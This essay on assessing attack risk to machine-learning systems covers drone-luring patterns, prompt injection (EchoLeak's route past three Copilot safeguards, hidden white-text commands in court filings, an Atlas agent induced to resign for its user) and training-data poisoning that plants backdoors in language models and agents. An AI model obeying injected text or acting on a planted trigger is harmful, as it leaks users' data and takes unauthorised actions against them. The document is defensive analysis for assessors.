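Attacks on drones have the clearest physical consequences. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow and film a person. The drone's network draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. Xie and colleagues printed an umbrella pattern that makes the network draw the box too small. The drone reacts as if the person were walking away and flies closer, until it hits the umbrella or is close enough to catch with a net gun.

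The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, with full knowledge of its network, and it pulled the drone within reach in every test. They then used it against the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, three commercial models, without full knowledge of their networks. These demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed.

Once the design exists, an attacker only has to carry an umbrella and open it. Most drones of this kind rely on cameras and commonly judge distance from the size of the bounding box around the person they are following, so when the box is wrong, they often have nothing to check it against. The attacker also doesn't need to find a way into the camera's view, because the drone is already following him.

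There is much less evidence about aircraft. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attacks as one of three significant challenges for networks that detect runways, but an unsolved problem in image tests is weak evidence of how much effort an attack at an airport would take. A pattern would have to be large enough for an approaching aircraft's camera to pick up, and airport staff might well notice it.

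Still, the fence that protects Valentin's runway camera may do less for a landing camera, which may also see roads and fields outside the airport during the approach. Valentin mentions a 2022 US Federal Aviation Administration report on landing guidance from a single camera. The developer of such a system can't count on a second sensor to catch the error and has to show what else would.

### Barriers that researchers have mostly assumed

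Memory, the software around the network and secrecy about the model have all made attacks less successful in experiments. Developers often rely on three other barriers, but the evidence for those is weaker.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is the most plausible of them. Nagata and colleagues' defence shows that a second source can expose an attack, but a developer has to show that the function uses one. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence of any source besides the camera. Manuals don't describe everything, so the cars may still use fusion, but an assessor can't assume that they do.

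Maps could help in the same way, since a car whose map shows a stop sign at a junction needn't depend on reading it. Wang and colleagues tested on a car park roof with temporary signs that no map contains, so their results can't show how much maps would help, and maps can't explain why most of their attacks failed. A map would also do little against a panel that imitates a vehicle, because vehicles aren't on maps. *SLAMSpoof* disrupts the match between sensor and map, so a car that depends more heavily on its map may be more vulnerable to it.

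The human driver is the last safeguard and will usually read a stop sign correctly even when stickers fool the network, so the harm from a missing dashboard symbol can reasonably be rated as low. The driver offers less protection when the car acts by itself. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites an earlier demonstration in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react. Needless braking is even harder to guard against, because the driver may be able to override the brake but can do nothing to help the driver behind.

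## When anyone can write to the system's input

To fool a camera, someone has to make an object, such as a sticker or an umbrella, and carry it to the right place. An attacker faces no such obstacle with an assistant that reads email, because it is built to accept text from strangers. The same is true of software that screens CVs, summarises court filings or browses the web. The argument from access assumes that the input channel is closed, but the owners of these systems have deliberately opened it.

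Another claim in the argument is that making a working input takes extreme effort. The earlier illustrative document attack scored only 4 points, but whether real attacks are that easy depends on what a language model does with the text it receives.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise this week's messages about a building project. The assistant works roughly like this:

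1. The software starts with the developer's instructions, which might include a rule against revealing confidential files.
2. It adds the employee's request.
3. It searches the mailbox and the company's files for relevant passages and adds those too.
4. It joins everything into one long text, the prompt, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
5. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete.
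6. The software displays the answer, or carries out any action that the answer requests, such as opening a file.

A stranger's email enters at step 3. The model assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | s, u, d), where s is the developer's instructions, u is the employee's request and d is the email. All three influence that probability in the same way, as earlier tokens in one sequence. Nothing in the calculation restricts the model to following instructions from s and u. Training can make the model much more likely to follow s than d, but a well-chosen d can still raise the probability of the answer an attacker wants.

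Web developers once had a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a name field. If the visitor types part of a command, the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never run the text.

Language models don't distinguish between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can put tags around outside text, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or use a second program to look for suspicious wording. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder. But they all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks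 it, and the tags themselves are just more tokens.

He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with special privileges that an unprivileged user can trick into misusing them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its owner has to plan for attacks that succeed.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential information. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

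The attacker needed very little access. He could email the employee but couldn't use the employee's Copilot or see its answers. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and didn't need to open the email or click on anything. An outsider's inability to see the output was a real obstacle to attacking the intrusion detectors discussed earlier. It matters less here, since an attacker can presumably practise on his own Copilot subscription.

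Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and Aim Security found a way round each of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed links in a less common format.
- The employee's browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request.

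The answer therefore contained an image whose web address included the stolen data, and the browser sent that data out when it tried to load the image. As with redundant vision networks, multiplying the three safeguards' separate failure rates would understate the risk, because an attacker can keep adjusting one email until it gets past all of them.

GCVE's (2025) copy of the vulnerability record for EchoLeak contains two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft scored the impact higher because it judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could also alter some data. Both agreed that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user action. EchoLeak therefore gets 3.9, the highest possible score, on the formula for ease of attack, which can give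 a physical attack at most 0.91.

The same record includes a likelihood estimate, which is rare. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of someone exploiting a flaw in the next 30 days, gives EchoLeak about 7%, higher than roughly 94% of the flaws it rates. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none", and Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the record existed, so an assessor would be unwise to use the 7% as the missing probability of attack.

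Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production system. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those earlier attacks typically required the user to click a link. Finding a way around Microsoft's safeguards took expertise, but until Microsoft fixed the service, anyone with the text of the email could have sent it to any company that used Copilot.

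### Hidden text in court filings

Two court cases from 2026 involved people with a motive and, as far as the record shows, no special skill. In July, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, filed a motion with extra text in tiny white type on a white page. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision, which describes text "formatted to be invisible to a human reader" but legible to software. The hidden text, as reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird, instructed any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and help reverse the denial of an earlier motion.

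No AI model read the hidden text. 404 Media, whose reporters found the text in the court's files themselves, reports that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading on paper. The plaintiff put more hidden messages in his next filings, some of them jokes. The judge ordered him to file on paper and in person from then on, ruling that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in an article on Mondaq).

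In the Brazilian case, the target did exist. Two lawyers filed an ordinary employment claim in Parauapebas, Pará, containing an instruction in white type that told any AI to respond to the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents. According to Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the court concluded that they meant to influence any system used by the other side or the court. In May, it fined them 10% of the claim's value, about US$16,000.

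Brazil's labour courts use an AI tool, Galileu, to help judges review documents. The court that developed it says in a statement, reproduced in translation in AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), that Galileu identified the attempted manipulation and alerted the judge. Zeller, citing the news outlet G1, adds that Galileu automatically blocked the suspicious text. The text's wording would have suited an assistant drafting the employer's defence at least as well as one helping the judge, but OAB-MT, the bar association of Mato Grosso, notes that the employer never contested the claim.

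Galileu's success is good evidence that screening works against an easy target. A program can detect white text by comparing what a file contains with what appears on the page. The same check would miss an instruction in plain view that reads like ordinary correspondence, as EchoLeak's did. TRT-7, a regional labour court, warns in a technical note that instructions can also be hidden in an attachment, a comment, a file's metadata or an image.

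In a note for the Brazilian courts of Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026) argues that the most effective barrier is for judges to use AI cautiously and under constant human control. The Connecticut case partly supports this, since a human reader caught the text, but he did so because of a gap on a printed page.

Parauapebas may not be an isolated case. In June, the bar association in Rondônia, another Brazilian state, suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands in a petition (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The investigation was still open, so this counts as an alleged attack.

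### A legal assistant that repeated a false quotation

In the third legal case, researchers carried out the attack, and it worked. *CaseBreak*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test of Vincent, vLex's assistant for lawyers. The researchers prepared a document like one a lawyer might find online and added a fake witness quotation containing web-page code at the bottom, in white type. When a user uploaded the document and asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent included the fake one, and the user's browser ran the code as if it were part of vLex's site. A false login screen then covered the conversation, and anything typed into it went to the researchers' server.

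Jones Walker, a US law firm, describes this as the same technique that failed in Connecticut and Brazil. The text was hidden in the same place, but the court filings told a model to disobey its user, while the fake quotation contained no order. Vincent did what the user had asked. A model that never followed instructions from a document could still have copied out the quotation, so better training against injected instructions might not have helped. An interface that displayed the answer as plain text instead of running it would have helped.

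PromptArmor also warned that the software stored conversations, so harmful code in an answer could run again each time someone opened the conversation. vLex fixed the problems before publication. PromptArmor still advised firms not to let staff upload documents from unverified sources. That advice is hard for lawyers to follow because they often have to read documents sent by the other side.

The table compares the cases. The skill ratings are judgements, in the terms of the points table for attack potential.

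| Case | Purpose | Skill | Access needed | Result | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Research | Expert | An employee's email address | Data leaked in tests | Several safeguards failed; Microsoft later repaired the service |
| Connecticut filing | Malicious | Layman | The right to file a document | No effect | No AI was in use; the judge noticed the white space |
| Brazilian petition | Malicious | Layman | The right to file a document | No effect | Screening caught the text |
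| vLex's assistant | Research | Proficient | A document that a lawyer would upload | False login screen | None at the time; vLex later fixed the software |

Both malicious attacks failed and both successful ones were research, which is a fair objection to claims about harm. But the effort argument still fails, because its last step was that hardly anyone makes the extreme effort an attack requires. Here the attackers only had to change the colour of some text, and two lawyers with an employment claim worth about US$160,000 and a man who had lost a motion tried it.

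### How often attacks succeed

A developer who can't rule out attempts may still argue that few of them will work. The highest published success rate is for ShadowLeak, a research attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The agent had access to a user's Gmail account and the web. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address. The researchers reported success in 100% of repeated controlled tests.

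That figure describes a finished attack against the version the researchers tested. It doesn't show how many drafts failed first or how a later version would respond. ShadowLeak was also hard to notice, because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the outgoing request might never appear in the victim's security logs. A company therefore can't rule out such attacks just because it hasn't seen any.

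In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Soon afterwards, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a shared document could redirect the agent, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks by training a language model to act as the attacker. This model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises its text and tries again, and training rewards it for attacks that succeed.

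In one example, the attacker model planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says that the attacker model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained the agent against these attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gives no success rate before or after the update, so an assessor can't tell from its account how much the training helped.

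The method is still worth copying, because a search that adapts to the assistant's responses comes closer to what an attacker would find than a fixed list of known injections does. OpenAI's attacker model also has the advantage of seeing the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't.

Even a low success rate can lead to a lot of harm. If an injection succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 users of the same assistant can expect about 100 successes. Repeated attempts on one person also add up, as they do for grey-box attacks. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy, but the attacker can vary the wording, and each additional email takes almost no effort or money.

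An assessor who receives a success rate from a developer should therefore find out how many attempts the testers made per target, whether they could adapt their attacks, and whether the safeguards outside the model were switched on. A rate of 1% per attempt and a rate of 1% after 100 attempts would look identical in a summary, but a system with the second rate is far harder to attack.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

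David C, the NCSC's technical director, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission is somewhat more credible because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest in persuading people that Atlas is safe.

They differ more about the implications. OpenAI is optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly will keep making new attacks harder. David C tells organisations that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He is particularly wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether, and of filters that block known phrases, which an attacker can endlessly reword.

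OpenAI's approach also depends on companies fixing flaws. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviewed flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. Willison says that an alarming number remained unfixed after the companies responsible had been given 90 or 120 days' notice. Although SQL injection had a reliable fix, David C recalls that it took a decade of compromises and data leaks before most websites were protected.

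### Limiting what the system may do

The sceptic's best reply is that easy injection need not mean serious harm. If an assistant can only sort incoming letters into folders, an attacker who takes complete control of it can do no more than misfile them. The assessor can then accept that attacks will happen and even succeed, and still exclude them from detailed analysis because the consequences are tolerable.

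To use this reply, the developer has to examine the system's permissions. David C advises assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and asking what the worst result would be. This resembles the emergency brake test in which the assessor replaces the network's output with the worst possible output. Nobody has to estimate how often attackers will try or how clever they will be.

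Suppose an assistant handles suppliers' emails and can pay invoices of up to $50,000. If it receives 10 attack messages a year, each with a 10% chance of triggering one payment, the expected loss is one payment, or $50,000 a year. If better training cuts the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $5,000, but attackers can bring it back to $50,000 by sending 100 messages instead of 10. If the payment software requires a person's approval for any payment over $50, and that person refuses the fraudulent requests, the loss can't exceed $5,000 even if all 100 messages succeed. This limit works whatever the model does, because ordinary program code enforces it.

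By Willison's test, a system risks leaking data when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. If the employee's browser had been unable to load outside images, the data would have stayed inside the company even if Copilot had followed all of the attacker's instructions. But removing the system's ability to send data out doesn't prevent other harms, such as a deleted file or an unauthorized payment.

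David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

This strict rule prevents an assistant from doing much of what people want, such as helping an employee who may need details from an internal document to answer a customer's email. Reddy and Gujral propose keeping outside text strictly separate from internal documents, and they acknowledge the same drawback, since the separation may cause Copilot to ignore relevant information. Developers will therefore feel pressure to relax such limits, and an assessment that depends on those limits holds only until somebody adds a new tool.

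Many developers compromise by asking the user to confirm important actions. OpenAI designs its agents to do this before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to check each request carefully. This helps, but people who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. Willison also describes attacks that change the agent's settings so that it no longer needs confirmation.

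An assistant that can only produce text can still do harm. The Connecticut plaintiff wanted a favourable summary, and the Brazilian lawyers wanted a weak response. If a judge or opposing lawyer had relied on the result, someone could have lost a case. A reader can catch this by checking the summary against the original, but not if they are using the summary to avoid reading the original. The assessor therefore has to consider both the software's permissions and the decisions people base on its answers.

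## When the training data is open to outsiders

A poisoning attack changes the model itself, so it can affect every user, even months after the attacker has finished, whereas a malicious email can mislead an assistant only when the assistant reads it. But the attacker first has to get data into the training set, and how hard that is depends mostly on where the developer's data comes from.

The claim that poisoning takes extreme effort fits a developer that collects its own training data much better than one that uses public data. If the developer of the emergency brake records images with its own test cars and pays its own staff to label them, an outsider would have to break into the company or get a job there to poison the data. But if the developer adds photographs from a public website, anyone can upload pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers and wrong labels.

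Developers don't always know whether their training data was open to outsiders. Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, gives the example of a picture that someone posts on social media for friends and a third party later collects to train a facial recognition system. Nobody was protecting the picture as training data when it was posted.

### Why sceptics put the likelihood near zero

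Raff and colleagues set the rate of poisoning attacks at about zero in their cost model, however much the attacker knows. They say that poisoning often fails in thorough tests, even when the tests favour the attacker. Developers can also check who labels their data, or go back to a version from before poisoning became a public threat. An attacker who has to change a lot of data would probably do better to try something else.

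In their 2025 revision, they add that they looked specifically for real cases of grey-box and black-box poisoning and found none. Their reasoning is sound for a developer that records and labels its own images. For a model that learns from the web, whether the reasoning holds depends on how hard it is to place data there and how much data the attacker needs.

### Buying a place in an image dataset

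*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten public image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, most of them with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images themselves, partly for copyright reasons, so each developer has to download them from those addresses. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can replace its images for every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards.

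An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues tested a smaller attack by training an image model on a private copy of the dataset in which they had replaced only 1,000 images. Because an attacker can't change the captions, they chose images whose captions already suited their purpose, on domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, the researchers made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

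They also bought some of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and watched for visitors. In six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker doesn't need to buy anything to tamper with Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Developers use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore make a false edit shortly before the software reaches an article, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to reduce that figure.

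They found no evidence that anyone had used the domain method. In one dataset, they found a domain that had changed owners and now served different images, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The lack of known cases supports the claim that few people try poisoning, but the $60 price counts against the claim that effort stops them.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research on language models often assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they should be harder to poison.

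Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The other half, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice that amount. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

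The attack was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They regard a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

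If an attacker needs a share s of T training tokens, and each poisoned document has L tokens, the attacker needs n = sT/L documents. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens. The table compares the 0.1% assumption with two others: that every model needs the share that was enough for the 600-million-parameter model, about 0.0035%, and that the number of documents is fixed.

| Training tokens | Documents at 0.1% | Documents at 0.0035% | Fixed number |
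|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion (hypothetical) | 8.9 million | 313,000 | 250, if the pattern holds |

When poisoning takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, a developer can't make it harder by collecting more text, and a wider search of the web gives the attacker more places to put the documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. But the last row of the table goes far beyond anything they tested.

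The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies, however, so an assessor can't use 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly use a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and runs commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which tested small add-ons to existing models, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

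Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only simple behaviours, and that more complex ones might need more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly argues that success with gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

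### Getting the documents through the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider would have to publish such documents and hope they got through the developer's collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely comments on web pages are to get through. They took pages from a public web archive, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through filters that developers use, without posting anything online.

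Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The chance that an attacker could get a comment into the training set through a randomly chosen page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting software.

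Most of those pages have no comments, though. An attacker who skips them needs only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments.

The true number is probably higher, because the comments that Graf and colleagues replaced had already got past any moderators. Their comments were short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in the other study were long and full of gibberish, which a quality filter might well reject. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims.

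Other routes into the training data may be closed to outsiders. Advertisements, for example, put outsiders' text on many websites, but Graf and colleagues found that the ads' main content didn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

### Whether the planted behaviour lasts

After a language model learns from web text, developers train it further on more carefully chosen examples. If this reliably removed planted behaviour, open web data would pose much less risk. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier research in which backdoors survived such training when 0.01% to 0.1% of the original data was poisoned. Two studies from 2026 report conflicting results on how backdoor survival changes with model size.

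Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes. In them, a file path containing the word "anthropic" called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

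Hu and colleagues gave the finished agents requests containing such paths and let them try each request 32 times. The largest agent issued the command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger, so a normal acceptance test would probably miss the backdoor.

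The difference between the two studies may come from what the researchers planted. A bias can affect any conversation about the two companies, so later training has a chance to correct it, but a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, which may never happen in clean examples.

The high success rate required about 500,000 documents, which made up 0.1% of the tokens in this study. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, which would take about 63,000 comments, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run with a weaker trigger, a string of rare characters that the attacker must also get the agent to read. So an outsider could perhaps post enough comments for the weak effect, but posting enough for the strong one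 looks far harder. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this.

### Learning directly from users

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users soon taught it to post racist messages. They needed only a Twitter account and no knowledge of machine learning. Raff and colleagues leave Tay out of their case studies because people manipulated it by hand, but this still counts as a poisoning attack.

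Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself from live data without anyone's approval. Raff and colleagues argue that Microsoft could have greatly reduced the risk by selecting the incoming data and reviewing each new version before release. A developer who stores users' data and trains on it later has time to do both. If the system learns while it runs, an assessor should find out who can stop an update before it reaches the public.

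### What signatures and other checks can stop

Raff and colleagues recommend that developers digitally sign each item of data together with its label. The signature is a code computed from both with a secret key, so it no longer matches if anyone later changes the image or the label. This defends against an intruder who gets into the company's files and relabels stop signs as speed limits.

A digital signature can't stop an attacker who acts before the developer signs the data. If the developer collects an image of a stop sign that somebody has already labelled "speed limit", they sign the wrong label, and the signature confirms only that nobody has changed it since. Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker could still alter an image before it reaches the labellers, or get hired as a labeller.

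Using several labellers makes the second route harder. If two other people independently label the stop sign, they will probably outvote the dishonest one. The attacker then has to design an image that misleads the model even when it is labelled correctly. This check works only for data that people label. A language model learns from web text by predicting the next token, so there are no labels to compare, and nobody could read trillions of tokens.

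Buying data from known suppliers limits who can contribute and gives the developer someone to question when the data looks wrong. It helps less if the supplier collects its data from the web, because strangers can still add or change material there. Souly and colleagues also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this possibility less.

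Once somebody has discovered the poisoning and knows when it began, the developer can limit the damage by going back to an earlier version of the data, but may then have to retrain the model from scratch. If a backdoor stays hidden, the developer may have no reason to go back. A language model trained only on old web text would also know nothing of recent events.

For datasets that list web addresses, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. A developer can then reject images that have changed since the maintainer collected them, so an attacker who buys a lapsed domain can't substitute new ones. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize or recompress pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million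 matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day so that editors can remove false edits. They estimate that editors catch about 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

Neither measure works for the web as a whole, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to wait for. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions, for example by requiring approval for risky commands. The emergency brake must act before anyone could approve it, so a developer who trains the brake's network on public photographs needs other protection, such as requiring radar to confirm an obstacle before full braking.

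## What the record of real attacks shows, and how attack costs are changing

Neither Raff and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues found real cases of the poisoning attacks they looked for. The small number of known attacks is evidence that future attacks will be rare only to the extent that the search for past attacks was thorough and attacks stay as difficult as they were.

### How real attackers evade a detector

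In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied attacks on machine-learning systems that companies use. The gradient in the title is the calculation behind the fast gradient sign method. Several of the researchers worked at companies including Meta and Norton.

A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The first three check whether a bot is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like an ordinary user's account. The fourth examines the content, and the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are most useful there. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer stopped them, and may get different responses to the same post. Attacks that send many variants in a short time tend to fail at the first layer.

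A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues its records of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The security company's detector scores each page and sends those with inconclusive scores to human analysts. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 had inconclusive scores. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that somebody might have designed to fool the detector. The other pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a company's new logo.

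The phishers' methods were crude. They blurred the logo on 23 of the 100 pages, cropped images on 20, and altered the style of the company's name on 25. On six pages, they left out both the name and the logo. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the phishers used gradient calculations to design any of the pages, but they can't prove it, because they can't tell from a finished page how it was designed.

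Other researchers often repeat this finding. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy cite it to argue that gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical, but they add no new observations of real attackers. An assessor shouldn't count such repetition as further evidence.

### Evidence for both answers

A sceptic can point out that even attackers with a financial motive didn't seem to use the methods common in the research literature. Deliberately evasive pages were also rare. If the unreviewed half of the 9,174 pages was similar, there were about 200 evasive pages that month, or at most about one page in 1,000. In Raff and colleagues' cost model, with equal error costs, a robust model would then be worth having only if it lost less than about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

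The same records undermine the claim that attacks take extreme effort. Phishers were trying to evade this one product every month, using tricks that need only basic image-editing software. The count of 200 is probably too low, because it includes only pages with uncertain scores. Pages that evaded the detector completely got low scores, so no analyst looked at them.

A phishing page that evades the detector must still fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people. Half of them judged ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged evasive ones, including some of the 100 from the security company. Participants recognised those real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so evading the detector had made the phishers' pages less convincing. But the researchers also made their own evasive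 pages using four types of alteration, and pages with three of those types were about as convincing as ordinary phishing pages. A more careful phisher might therefore evade the detector without making the page less convincing.

A flat picture of a person could be the emergency brake's equivalent of a blurred logo. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Nassi and colleagues in which real cars stopped for such "phantom" figures. The network had correctly recognised a human shape, and the attackers needed no gradients. Because this was research, it doesn't show that anyone does this to strangers' cars.

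### Twelve days or forty-two

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could submit as many versions as they liked and see each detector's score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers ranked these teams by how many queries they had sent to the detectors, which ranged from 320 to 9,982.

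The ranking is a poor measure of effort. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

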